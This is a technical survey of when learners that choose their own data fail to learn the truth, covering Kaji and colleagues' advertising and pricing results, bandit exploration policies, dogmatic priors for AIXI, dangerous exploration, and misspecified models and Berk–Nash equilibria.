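Kaji and colleagues call these beliefs Berk–Nash equilibria, a term from economics for steady states of learning. These equilibria exist, but a firm might not end up at one. Random variation in sales keeps changing the firm's estimates, which changes its spending. Data from two different spending levels are enough, in principle, to identify a straight line, but whether the firm learns the truth depends on how much its spending varies in total.

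### Slope precision

The measure of what the firm knows about the slope is its slope precision $V$, which is 1 divided by the posterior variance of the slope. Each period it grows according to

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \frac{A_t}{A_t+1}\,D_t^2$$

Here $A_t$ is the number of observations so far plus a constant for the weight of the prior, and $D_t$ is the gap between the next action and the average of past actions. If $A_t$ is 99, spending 1 more than the average adds 0.99 to the slope precision, and spending 0.1 more adds only 0.0099. Spending the average adds nothing to the slope precision, although it still helps the firm estimate average sales at that level. Apart from the prior's contribution, slope precision is the sum of squared deviations of past spending from its average.

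Kaji and colleagues prove that, with probability one, one of two outcomes occurs. If slope precision grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the true baseline and slope, which is complete learning. If slope precision levels off at a finite value $V$, spending settles at some amount, and the firm correctly predicts average sales at that amount, but its estimate of the slope converges to a wrong number. The firm also never becomes certain of the slope, because the standard deviation of its posterior never falls below $1/\sqrt{V}$.

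### Why the variation dries up

Suppose that the firm has been running for a long time, and that its next spending level differs from its past average by a small gap $D$. Sales then come out higher or lower than predicted by $\varepsilon$. The firm has to divide this surprise between the baseline and the slope. Because it is spending close to its usual amount, it attributes nearly all of the surprise to the baseline, and the slope estimate moves by only about $D\varepsilon/V$. Spending equals the slope estimate, so it moves by the same amount. The average of past spending hardly changes, so the new gap is approximately

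$$D_{\text{new}} \approx \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{V}\right) D$$

The random factor in brackets averages 1, but multiplying many such factors together usually gives a small number. If $V$ is 10, a surprise of +1 multiplies the gap by 1.1 and a surprise of −1 multiplies it by 0.9, so one of each leaves 0.99 of the original gap. After 1,000 periods with equal numbers of both, less than 1% of the gap remains. As the gap shrinks, the firm gets less information about the slope, so its estimate and spending move even less.

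This shrinkage gets weaker as slope precision grows. If $V$ is 100, the same 1,000 surprises leave 95% of the gap. The gaps still shrink so quickly that their squares have a finite sum, and slope precision levels off. Most of the proof is devoted to showing this, because slope precision might have grown fast enough to keep the variation going.

The argument requires the learner to act differently under beliefs about the slope that its data cannot distinguish. If a firm spends 8, its data cannot distinguish a baseline of 26 and a slope of 8 from a baseline of 10 and a slope of 10, because both predict sales of 90. A firm that maximizes profit meets the requirement because it would spend 8 under the first belief and 10 under the second. A firm that aims only to sell 90 does not, because it would spend 8 under both.

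To state this in general, let $h(a,b)$ be the action the learner would take if it were certain that the intercept was $a$ and the slope was $b$. The condition, which Kaji and colleagues call transversality, is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial b} \neq h\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial a}$$

For the advertiser, $h = b$, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

Responding to beliefs gets in the way of learning, even though a responsive learner might be expected to vary its actions more. The response introduces the random factor in the formula for the gap, and without that factor the gap would not shrink.

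### What the theorem covers

The main theorem requires the policy to be a smooth function of the posterior when the learner is close to certain, and to satisfy transversality at the true intercept and slope. When both conditions hold, the slope estimate converges to a wrong number with probability 1, except for a set of true intercept and slope pairs that has probability zero under any normal prior.

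Many ordinary policies meet the theorem's conditions. Kaji and colleagues verify them for myopic firms choosing advertising budgets or prices and for a myopic central bank trying to control inflation. A central bank that takes its uncertainty into account is more cautious than one that treats its estimates as exact, but both fail to learn, so caution is not the cause. The theorem also covers policies not derived from a goal, such as a rule that sets a budget at a fixed amount plus some multiple of the estimated return. Failure is typical of smooth policies in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can turn any policy with bounded derivatives that does learn into one that almost never does. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) extends the result to learners that value future payoffs but discount them at a fixed rate.

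A limit on spending can also stop learning, simply because it can keep spending from varying. If a firm may spend at most 20 and believes the slope is above 20, it spends 20 every period. If the true slope is 25, the firm never learns this, but it loses nothing, because 20 is the best it can do within the limit.

Another theorem shows that a firm that starts close enough to a self-confirming belief, and is sure enough of it, will stay close to it forever with a probability as near to 1 as one likes. This applies to every such belief whose recommended spending lies strictly within the allowed range, including the belief in a slope of 8 and a baseline of 26. In Heidhues and colleagues (2018), people had lasting false beliefs of this kind because they never revised an inflated view of their own ability, whereas the firm here is willing to revise everything. However, the theorem does not specify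 how sure the firm must be at the start, and a prior that is sure enough may give the truth very little probability.

A simulation in the same paper shows that firms can go wrong without such a prior. It follows 2,000 firms that can spend between 0 and 20, with a true baseline and slope of 10. They all start with the same prior, which is centered on the truth but has a standard deviation of about 3.2 for the slope. After 5,000 periods, their estimates lay very close to the curve of self-confirming beliefs and had almost stopped moving. Of these firms, 56% overestimated their baseline and therefore underestimated advertising, and 44% did the reverse. Kaji and colleagues call the two groups overconfident and underconfident. The firms differed only in the random variation in their sales. (The split between the groups applies to this particular truth and prior.)

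### How much does the error matter?

Any estimate based on a finite amount of data will almost surely miss the exact truth, so converging to a wrong number with probability 1 is a problem mainly because the error never shrinks. The learner's stated uncertainty is still accurate on average over the prior, as it is under any policy.

A firm whose slope estimate settles at 8 with a posterior standard deviation of 1 is very unsure of its baseline. It estimates the baseline at 26 with a standard deviation of about 8, so the true value of 10 is only two standard deviations away. "Overconfident" here means that the firm's estimate of its baseline is too high, not that its margins of error are too narrow.

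A firm can lose little profit even when its beliefs are far off, because profit changes slowly near its maximum. A firm that believes the slope is $b$ loses $(10-b)^2/2$ per period. If it believes the slope is 9, it thinks its baseline is 19, nearly twice the true value, but it loses less than 1% of its potential profit.

The belief can cost the firm more when it faces a new decision. Suppose an advertising platform introduces a fixed fee of 40 per period for any firm that advertises. The firm that believes the slope is 8 and the baseline is 26 expects to earn $58 - 40 = 18$ if it continues and 26 if it stops. It stops and earns 10, when it could have earned 20 by paying the fee and spending 10.

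At least this mistake is informative. If the firm has a long record of spending 8 and a slope precision of 1, one period of average sales without advertising moves both estimates to about 10. A decision the firm could not reverse, such as selling its marketing division, would be worse.

### When the learner can escape

Learning can resume if something other than the learner's beliefs varies its actions. Kaji and colleagues acknowledge that outside data, mandated experiments, competitors' actions or natural variation could change their conclusion. Even small variation can be enough. Suppose billing errors randomly push the advertiser's spending up or down by 0.1 each period, and the advertiser records what it actually spent. Each error adds about 0.01 to slope precision, whatever the advertiser believes, so slope precision grows without limit and the advertiser eventually learns the truth.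 The errors cost it only about 0.005 per period.

This is probably the most important limit on the theorem, since few real budgets follow a formula exactly. But such small variation can take a long time to make a difference. After 100 periods the errors have added only 1 to slope precision, and the standard deviation of the slope takes 10,000 periods to fall to about 0.1. A firm may therefore close before it corrects its false belief.

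The theorem also assumes that the true intercept and slope never change. In *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, Keskin and Zeevi (2017) study a related learner that treats its latest estimate as exact, and find that this estimate can converge to a false value if the truth stays fixed. They also show that change can sometimes make learning easier, since the learner may avoid this error if the truth drifts away from the uninformative point at a certain critical rate.

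The assumption of normally distributed noise seems less important. In *Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response*, Khezeli and Bitar (2016) consider an electric utility that faces a straight-line demand curve with bounded noise, and they also note that reliable estimates require the sum of squared price deviations to keep growing. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) use a model where the noise need not be normal, and describe incomplete learning as a known weakness of greedy pricing based on ordinary least squares. In Harrison and colleagues' model, each customer either buys or doesn't, so the noise is not normal there either. Learners can therefore get stuck under other kinds of noise, but these results do not show that they get stuck with probability 1. In the crossing-curves example, a seller facing the steep curve still has a 20% chance of learning the truth.

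Learners that aim at a target can do better. Kaji and colleagues consider one that tries to keep the outcome close to 0. Suppose its prior is centered on an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, with a small variance $s$ for each, and the true values are drawn from that prior. Then it learns the truth with probability at least $1 - 32s$, which is about 97% when $s$ is 0.001.

The learner keeps learning about the slope because it keeps adjusting its action. After $t$ observations, its estimate of the average outcome typically has an error of about $1/\sqrt{t}$, and its action keeps moving by a similar amount in response. The squares of these movements are about $1/t$, so their sum grows without limit, but only as fast as $\log t$. By this rough calculation, when the true slope is 1, a million rounds add only about 14 to the slope precision. That much precision alone would leave a standard deviation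 of 0.27.

Aiming at a target does not guarantee learning, however. According to Keskin and Zeevi's 2014 paper, Anderson and Taylor proposed a policy of this kind in 1976 for problems such as finding the drug dose that keeps a patient's response steady. Their simulations looked promising, but Lai and Robbins showed in 1982 that the estimates can fail to converge to the truth. Adding a second goal can also prevent learning. Suppose a central bank aims at an inflation target but also wants to avoid large policy moves. Unless inflation would average exactly the target without intervention, transversality holds again and the bank almost surely never learns the true effect of its policy.

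## How much exploration is enough to learn the truth?

A learner can be sure of learning the truth only if its information keeps growing without limit, but a learner that discounts future payoffs often does better if it stops exploring at some point. The greedy sellers and advertisers who got stuck ignored what an action could teach them. A learner that values this information explores more, but usually still stops eventually.

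### What a trial is worth

Suppose a familiar option gives a reward of 0.5 every period. A new option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and otherwise gives 0. A learner who thinks there is a 40% chance that the new option is good expects 0.48 from trying it. That is 0.02 less than the familiar option gives, so a greedy learner won't try it. But a learner who tries it can keep using it if the results are encouraging and go back to the familiar option if they are poor. The expected gain from these better later choices is the value of the information.

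How much that gain counts depends on the learner's discount factor $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.9, a payoff next period counts 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two periods away counts 0.81 times as much. The best policy for a discounted bandit problem with independent options is to pick the option with the highest Gittins index, which *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) writes as

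$$\nu = \sup_{\tau}\; \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t\right]}$$

Here $r_t$ is the payoff after $t$ periods and $\tau$ is a rule for when to quit. The index is the highest discounted average payoff the learner can get by trying the option and choosing when to quit. If the new option is equally likely to be good or bad, its expected payoff is 0.5, but its index is 0.53 when $\delta$ is 0.9 and 0.58 when $\delta$ is 0.99.

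The table gives the best policy for a learner who starts at 50% and tries the new option when indifferent.

| Discount factor | Stops trying when the chance of "good" falls below | Failures minus successes at that point | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 50% | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 11 | 1.2% |

Patience reduces the chance of a lasting mistake, but no discount factor below 1 eliminates it. A learner who is nearly sure that the option is bad expects to lose almost 0.1 by trying it again. The possible gain is finite after discounting, and the learner weights it by a very small probability, so the learner stops trying the option. Even a good option sometimes starts badly enough for this to happen.

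### Sellers who rationally stop learning

Economists first studied this problem in pricing. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) treated each of a finite set of prices as an option with an unknown average profit. He showed that a seller who maximizes discounted profit may settle on the wrong price. Tehrani and colleagues remark that later bandit theory makes this less surprising, since the optimal policy always settles on one option after trying the others finitely many times.

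A seller who can choose any price can experiment more cheaply by changing the price slightly. McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, showed that the seller may still never learn the true demand curve. For two straight demand curves that cross, he found cases where the optimal discounted policy can converge to the price at the crossing, where a sale is equally likely under both curves and the seller can't use sales to tell them apart.

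The seller who charges 6 and gives the steep curve a probability of 4/9 shows why small experiments may not be worthwhile. Changing the price by a small amount $d$ costs about $0.67d^2$ in expected profit. If daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, what the seller learns from the change raises its expected profit on each later day by about $0.11d^2$. Halving the price change cuts both the cost and the benefit to a quarter, so making the experiment smaller doesn't make it a better deal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains add up to $0.96d^2$ and the experiment pays. With a factor of 0.5, they add up to only $0.11d^2$. (The seller may also learn more from the price changes that follow, which these figures leave out.)

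*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) studied the problem more generally and showed that beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not necessarily to the truth. Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem. *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning* (Kiefer and Nyarko, 1989) showed that beliefs and actions converge when the unknown relationship is a straight line, with few assumptions about the distributions involved.

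*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) gave a simple proof that optimal discounted learning in bandit problems is incomplete. Rothschild had shown this for two options with yes-or-no payoffs, and Banks and Sundaram had shown it in 1992 for priors that allow only finitely many possibilities. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) stresses that the result requires discounting, because Kelly proved in 1981 that the undiscounted version of the Gittins rule learns completely. In the example above, as $\delta$ approaches 1, the new option's index approaches 0.6, the best rate it could have, however unlikely the learner thinks that rate is.

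### Would a patient advertiser learn?

These results left open how often an optimal learner fails when it can vary its action continuously. Kaji and colleagues answer this for straight-line relationships in the second part of their work, dated December 2026. They prove that for every discount factor below 1, an optimal learner almost surely ends up with a wrong slope at almost all "regular" values of the true intercept and slope. At a regular value, a single action is best. If that action is inside the allowed range, the payoff must curve down around it and depend on the average outcome there. If it is at an edge, the payoff must still be rising toward that edge. In the advertising example, this excludes only slopes for which the best spending is at the edge of the range and the payoff has levelled off there.

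A rough calculation suggests why patience doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the firm has settled at its usual spending and has slope precision $V$. Spending $d$ more or less for one period costs $d^2/2$. It also reduces the variance of the slope from $1/V$ to about $1/(V+d^2)$. The firm's expected loss per period from not knowing the slope is half this variance, so a small deviation saves about $d^2/(2V^2)$ in each later period. The deviation therefore pays only if

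$$V^2 < \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, the firm should stop experimenting when $V$ reaches 3, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.58 for the slope. With a factor of 0.999, it should continue until $V$ is about 32, which leaves a standard deviation of 0.18. A more patient firm estimates the slope more precisely, but still stops before learning it exactly.

The calculation leaves out how spending would change in response to a new slope estimate, and most of the difficulty comes from those changes. Kaji and colleagues' earlier theorem covered only policies that respond smoothly to beliefs, whereas an optimal policy can jump between equally good actions. They handle these jumps by showing that, near certainty, the optimal action stays very close to a smooth rule. The difference is at most proportional to the square of the sum of two quantities: the remaining uncertainty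 about the average outcome, and the gap between the smooth rule's action and the average of past actions. Deliberate experiments this small cannot stop the variation in spending from dying out.

Therefore, no policy with a positive chance of learning the truth at regular values is optimal for any discount factor below 1. In the advertising problem, the firm can work out before it begins that its best policy will almost surely leave it with a wrong estimate of the slope, and it still has no reason to change the policy.

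Kaji and colleagues also simulated firms with a discount factor of 0.6 and a true slope of 1. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was 0.53 for firms that started at 0.5 and 1.36 for firms that started at 1.5. From another starting belief, some firms' estimates stopped changing near a wrong slope while other firms kept learning. Firms with a discount factor of 0.6 are very impatient, and the starting beliefs were fairly firm, so these simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show how large the errors would usually be.

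Complete learning requires giving up less payoff than the theorem might suggest. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, found that a learner can always come as close as it likes to the optimal payoff and still learn everything the data could reveal. For example, it can postpone its experiments. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, whatever the learner does after 100 periods changes its discounted average payoff by less than 0.00003. It could therefore follow the optimal policy for 100 periods and then experiment as much as it likes. The loss would be tiny when valued from the first period, but noticeable when valued from the later periods in which the experiments take place.

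An infinitely patient learner has no such conflict. Kaji and colleagues show that a policy achieves the best long-run average exactly when its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A policy that loses 1,000 in its first million rounds and 10,000 in its first hundred million meets this standard, because its loss per round goes to zero. Most research on bandit algorithms uses a standard of this kind, so the algorithms it produces explore in ways that a discounting learner would reject. Tehrani and colleagues give another reason to want complete learning. The optimal Bayesian policy is best on average over the markets a seller might have faced, but the seller faces only one of them and may prefer a guarantee that holds in every market.

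### How to keep learning, and what it costs

When the options are unrelated, the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Tehrani and colleagues cite Lai and Robbins's (1985) result that the lowest achievable regret then grows in proportion to $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. UCB policies achieve this rate because an option's uncertainty bonus keeps rising until the learner tries it again. Wang and colleagues approximate UCB1 by assuming that it keeps the sum of average and bonus equal across options. By this approximation, if one of two options is 0.5 worse than the other, UCB1 tries the worse one about 62 times in 10,000 rounds, for a total loss of about 31, and about 108 times in a million rounds, for a total loss of about 54.

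Thompson sampling also tries inferior options at a logarithmic rate, though its intervals can be unreliable when options tie. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) explain why it keeps learning in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. The posterior probability of the true hypothesis never goes to zero, so the learner keeps drawing it and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts that another policy would do better, the learner eventually draws that hypothesis too, tests the prediction and finds that it fails.

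Random trials are simpler, but it is harder to choose how many to make. A learner that picks at random in a fixed 5% of rounds keeps learning, but it also keeps choosing options it has learned are worse. If it picks at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, it makes about 10 random trials in 10,000 rounds and 14 in a million. The total still grows without limit, but 10 trials provide little evidence for telling apart options that are close in quality. With probability $1/t^2$, the learner makes only 1.6 random trials on average over the whole run, so if it favors the wrong option, it may never find out.

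Even exploring with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ can be too little outside ordinary bandit problems. Cohen and colleagues point out that the learner may miss something visible only at increasingly rare moments. If an option shows its value only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the expected number of random trials in those rounds is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, even if the learner continues forever.

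A learner can lose much less to exploration when the options are related. With two possible demand curves, a sale at almost any price helps to tell them apart. Harrison and colleagues tested two simple changes to the myopic seller's policy. One keeps the price at least a set distance from the crossing point. The other charges a chosen experimental price whenever the seller's belief gets close to the trap. Under both policies, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive. In a simulation with 2,000 customers, the best version of the experimental-price policy lost about four customers' worth of profit. When the experimental price was the crossing point, the loss was about 144 customers' worth, because the seller learned nothing from those experiments.

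The advertiser's problem lies between these cases. The advertiser can learn the slope only by moving away from its usual spending, but it can choose how far to move. Suppose slope precision starts at 1, and the advertiser randomly spends slightly more or less than would be best given its slope estimate. The table treats only these deliberate deviations as informative about the slope. The losses include those from the deviations and those from acting on an imprecise estimate.

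| Size of deviation in period $t$ | Slope precision after 10,000 periods | Expected loss over 10,000 periods | Expected loss over 1,000,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 11 | 520 | 35,000 |
| Always 0.1 | 101 | 280 | 5,500 |
| $0.7/t^{1/4}$ | 100 | 150 | 1,500 |

Every schedule except "none" eventually reveals the true slope, because the squared deviations add up to infinity. But deviations of $1/\sqrt t$ add information so slowly that the firm acts on a poor estimate for a very long time. A constant deviation gives a precise estimate early, but the firm then keeps losing money to gain precision it hardly needs. The last schedule balances these two losses, and its total loss over $T$ periods grows as $\sqrt T$. Tehrani and colleagues report a similar rate, $\sqrt{T\log T}$, for a pricing policy by Kleinberg and Leighton that works when customers'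 valuations are random draws from an unknown distribution.

Differences between cases sometimes provide enough variation to learn from without deliberate experiments. Suppose advertising is cheap in some seasons and expensive in others, so that spending $x$ costs $0.8x^2/2$ or $1.25x^2/2$. A greedy firm with a slope estimate of 10 then spends 12.5 in cheap periods and 8 in expensive ones. If the two kinds of period are equally common, each period adds about 5 to the precision of the slope estimate. After 100 periods, the slope's standard deviation is below 0.05, and the firm has given up no profit to learn it.

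Varied cases help a learner explore only if they differ enough to change which action looks best. A clinic that gives each patient the drug with the higher predicted benefit will learn about both drugs if each seems to suit some patients. But if bad luck makes the clinic underrate one drug so badly that it seems to suit nobody, treating a wide variety of patients will not correct the mistake.

### Low regret or accurate estimates

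A learner can find the best option without learning much about the others. Suppose one option's average payoff is $\Delta$ below the best option's, and its payoffs have standard deviation $\sigma$. Trying it $n$ times loses $n\Delta$ in expected payoff and estimates its average with a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The expected loss times the squared standard error is therefore about $\sigma^2\Delta$, whatever $n$ is. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, reducing the standard error to 0.1 means an expected loss of 10, and reducing it to 0.01 means an expected loss of 1,000.

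*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off for experiments in which one person's treatment can affect other people. For the error in the estimated treatment effect to shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, as in an ordinary trial, regret must grow in proportion to $T$. Wang and colleagues credit Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023) with working out the frontier between regret and estimation error, the combinations where neither can improve without worsening the other. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends the idea to learners that choose several options at once, and gives algorithms that reach the frontier.

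Some practical goals conflict less with low regret. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) considers an experimenter who wants to finish early and then give everyone else the treatment that seems best. In very large populations, the experiment can be much shorter than under a standard low-regret policy, with almost no increase in total regret. The experimenter can choose between a shorter experiment and lower regret by adjusting one parameter of a leading algorithm. This suits someone who needs to know which treatment is best, but anyone who needs to know how much worse the others are still has to collect enough observations of them.

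### A prior can forbid every test

The learners discussed so far stopped exploring because they expected to lose more from further tests than they would gain. A prior can also keep a learner from testing anything at all, however patient it is. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian agent. AIXI chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. It gives some prior probability to every computable environment, but this doesn't guarantee that it will recover from a bad starting belief.

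Leike and Hutter build a "dogmatic prior" around an arbitrary computable policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, one such prior assigns 91% probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The agent therefore expects at most 0.09 from deviating. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from following the policy, it never deviates, even if another action would give a reward of 1 every time.

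Evidence cannot lower the 91% while the agent follows the policy, because the agent considers each observation equally likely whether or not it is in the punishing environment. This is an extreme form of self-confirming belief. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a dogmatic prior can make AIXI keep choosing any option in a bandit problem, as long as that option's expected reward is above zero.

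This example shows that a prior isn't necessarily safe just because it gives every possibility some weight. An agent with such a prior will learn to predict the results of the policy it follows, but may never learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. Nobody would choose this particular prior on purpose, so we can't conclude that Bayesian agents usually behave like the one in this example.

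Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate exploration component, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as an example. With the prior above, a Thompson sampler initially has about a 9% chance of drawing something other than the punishing environment each time it samples, and may then do something the dogma forbids. If nothing terrible happens, that immediately refutes the dogma. But the dogma might be true, in which case the agent is punished for exploring.

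### When exploring is dangerous

Cohen and colleagues study agents that are guaranteed to approach the best performance still available to them in every computable environment. They show that such an agent can never give up on an action for good. However often the action has brought low reward, some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen so far and would give maximum reward forever after one more try. To perform well in that environment too, the agent has to keep trying the action. The same argument applies to every computable course of action, in every recognizable situation that keeps coming up.

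If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point where it no longer has recognizable opportunities to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot harm itself in the real world probably cannot do much else. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximum reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring.

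Much of the theory of exploration avoids this problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake. In a bandit problem, choosing a bad option wastes one round, and every option remains available afterward. This assumption is reasonable for testing headlines and most prices, but not for flying an aircraft or treating a patient. The guarantee that leads to disaster also covers an unusually broad range of environments, and a learner that can rule out most of them in advance doesn't need to test everything.

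An ordinary Bayesian agent may sensibly stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The prior gives a 50% chance that this date never comes and a 25% chance that it has already passed. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start and then keeping whichever action is better is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in period 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another try at any later time is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops, although the risky action could start giving rewards in the next period.

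Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. It is not guaranteed to find the best policy, because the mentor may never try the actions that would reveal it. Its safety depends on the mentor avoiding dangerous actions, though the mentor need not recognize them as dangerous. Cohen and colleagues expect that in complex environments people will often avoid a harmful sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar.

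## What does the learner come to believe when its model is wrong?

A learner whose model is wrong usually comes to believe whichever of its hypotheses best fits the data it collects, and those data depend on what it already believes. It can become certain of something false or switch between false beliefs forever.

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses is true. The sellers and advertisers who got stuck in the earlier examples had correct models. Some of the advertisers in Kaji and colleagues overrated their baseline, but their stated uncertainty was still right on average over the prior. If the prior gives the truth no probability, an average over the prior no longer describes what will happen to the learner.

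### The closest hypothesis

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an example in which the learner does not choose its data. A signal takes the value a with probability 2/3 and b otherwise. The learner considers only two possible values for the probability of a, 4/5 and 1/2, and initially thinks them equally likely.

The learner's belief depends on how far each hypothesis is from the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the true distribution and $Q$ is the one a hypothesis predicts, the divergence is

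$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

This is the average amount, per observation, by which the log probability of the data under the truth exceeds their log probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For the hypothesis of 4/5, it comes to

$$\tfrac23\log\frac{2/3}{4/5} + \tfrac13\log\frac{1/3}{1/5} \approx 0.049$$

and for the hypothesis of 1/2 it is 0.057. (Liang's figures are 0.021 and 0.025, because they use base-10 logarithms.) The difference of 0.008 per observation accumulates. After 100 typical observations the odds for 4/5 are only about 2 to 1, but after 1,000 they are about 2,700 to 1. Berk proved the general result in 1966: with independent data from a fixed source, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. The learner in the example becomes certain that the probability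 is 4/5, although it is 2/3.

The closest hypothesis in this sense is not always the nearest number. If the true success rate is 0.9, a hypothesis of 1 is nearer than one of 0.5, but the first failure rules out the hypothesis of 1. When results are normally distributed with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared error in the predicted mean divided by $2\sigma^2$.

A learner with a wrong model can still reach the right answer to the question that matters. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) describes a learner who studies a quantity that partly persists from one period to the next and wrongly assumes that the random shocks to it are normally distributed. In the long run, the learner still infers the correct degree of persistence.

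### When actions decide which hypothesis is closest

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend Berk's idea to learners who choose their data. They weight the divergence for each action by how often the learner takes it. If $\sigma(x)$ is the share of the time spent on action $x$, the distance of a hypothesis $\theta$ from the truth is

$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_x \sigma(x)\, D\big(Q(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)\big)$$

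where $Q(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the true distribution of results after action $x$ and $Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x)$ is the distribution that the hypothesis predicts. A hypothesis can be badly wrong about an action without losing any support if the learner never takes that action.

The policy still cancels out of Bayes' rule for any given record. But when the model is wrong, two learners who follow different policies can become certain of different things, even if both keep trying every action. If the model were correct, enough data on every action would bring them to the same answer.

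One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman, shows how an action can produce the evidence that supports it. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, and watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback, plus noise.

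Suppose the instructor begins by criticizing every below-average performance and praising the rest. The criticized performances average −0.80 and the next ones average 0, so criticism seems to add 0.80. Praise seems to subtract 0.80 for the same reason. The instructor therefore starts to criticize some good performances too, even though the instructor loses, say, $1.81s$ in reputation for criticizing a performance that is $s$ above average.

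This process settles when the instructor criticizes every performance up to one standard deviation above average, which is 84% of them. Only outstanding performances get praise, and these tend to be followed by the largest drops. Praise therefore seems to lower performance by 1.53, while criticism seems to raise it by 0.29. The apparent advantage of criticism over praise has grown from 1.60 to 1.81, just enough to justify criticizing that many performances.

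### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The instructor has reached what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This is a pattern of actions and a belief that meet two conditions:

- Every action the learner takes is the best one given the belief.
- The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest weighted divergence $K(\sigma,\theta)$, given how often the learner takes each action.

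If the model is correct, the second condition means that the learner correctly predicts the results of its own actions, so the belief is self-confirming. With a wrong model, the learner may mispredict the results of even the actions it takes all the time.

The harm depends on which part of the model is wrong, as another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples shows. A taxpayer doesn't realize that tax rates rise with income. Suppose that, in suitable units, someone who earns $z$ pays $0.25z^2$ in tax, and that the effort needed to earn $z$ costs the equivalent of $0.5z^2$. The best income is then 2/3. A taxpayer who thinks that tax is a fixed percentage of income learns the average rate, mistakes it for the rate on the next dollar, and earns 0.8. This is 20% too much and leaves the taxpayer 4% worse off. A taxpayer who instead fits a straight line with an intercept learns the correct rate on the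 next dollar and earns exactly 2/3, even though the line gives the wrong tax at every other income.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if a learner's behavior converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. They did not prove that behavior always converges, or that a learner can reach every such equilibrium. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, showed that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it meets a stricter condition, roughly that the learner can justify it under every best-fitting prediction. If the action is the only best choice in all these cases, then for any probability below 1, some starting beliefs lead to it with at least that probability.

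### A seller who never settles

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a seller with a wrong model of demand can keep changing its price forever. Esponda and Pouzo give a more general version with two possible prices, 2 and 10. True average demand at a price of $p$ is $42-4p$, so the seller earns 68 a day at the low price and 20 at the high one. But the seller considers only straight demand lines with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a downward slope between 3 and 3.5, so it underestimates how strongly customers respond to price.

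The cycle is easiest to see if the seller considers just two of these lines:

| Demand | Average sales at 2 | Average sales at 10 | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: $42-4p$ | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Shallow: $40-3p$ | 34 | 10 | 10 |
| Steep: $37-3.5p$ | 30 | 2 | 2 |

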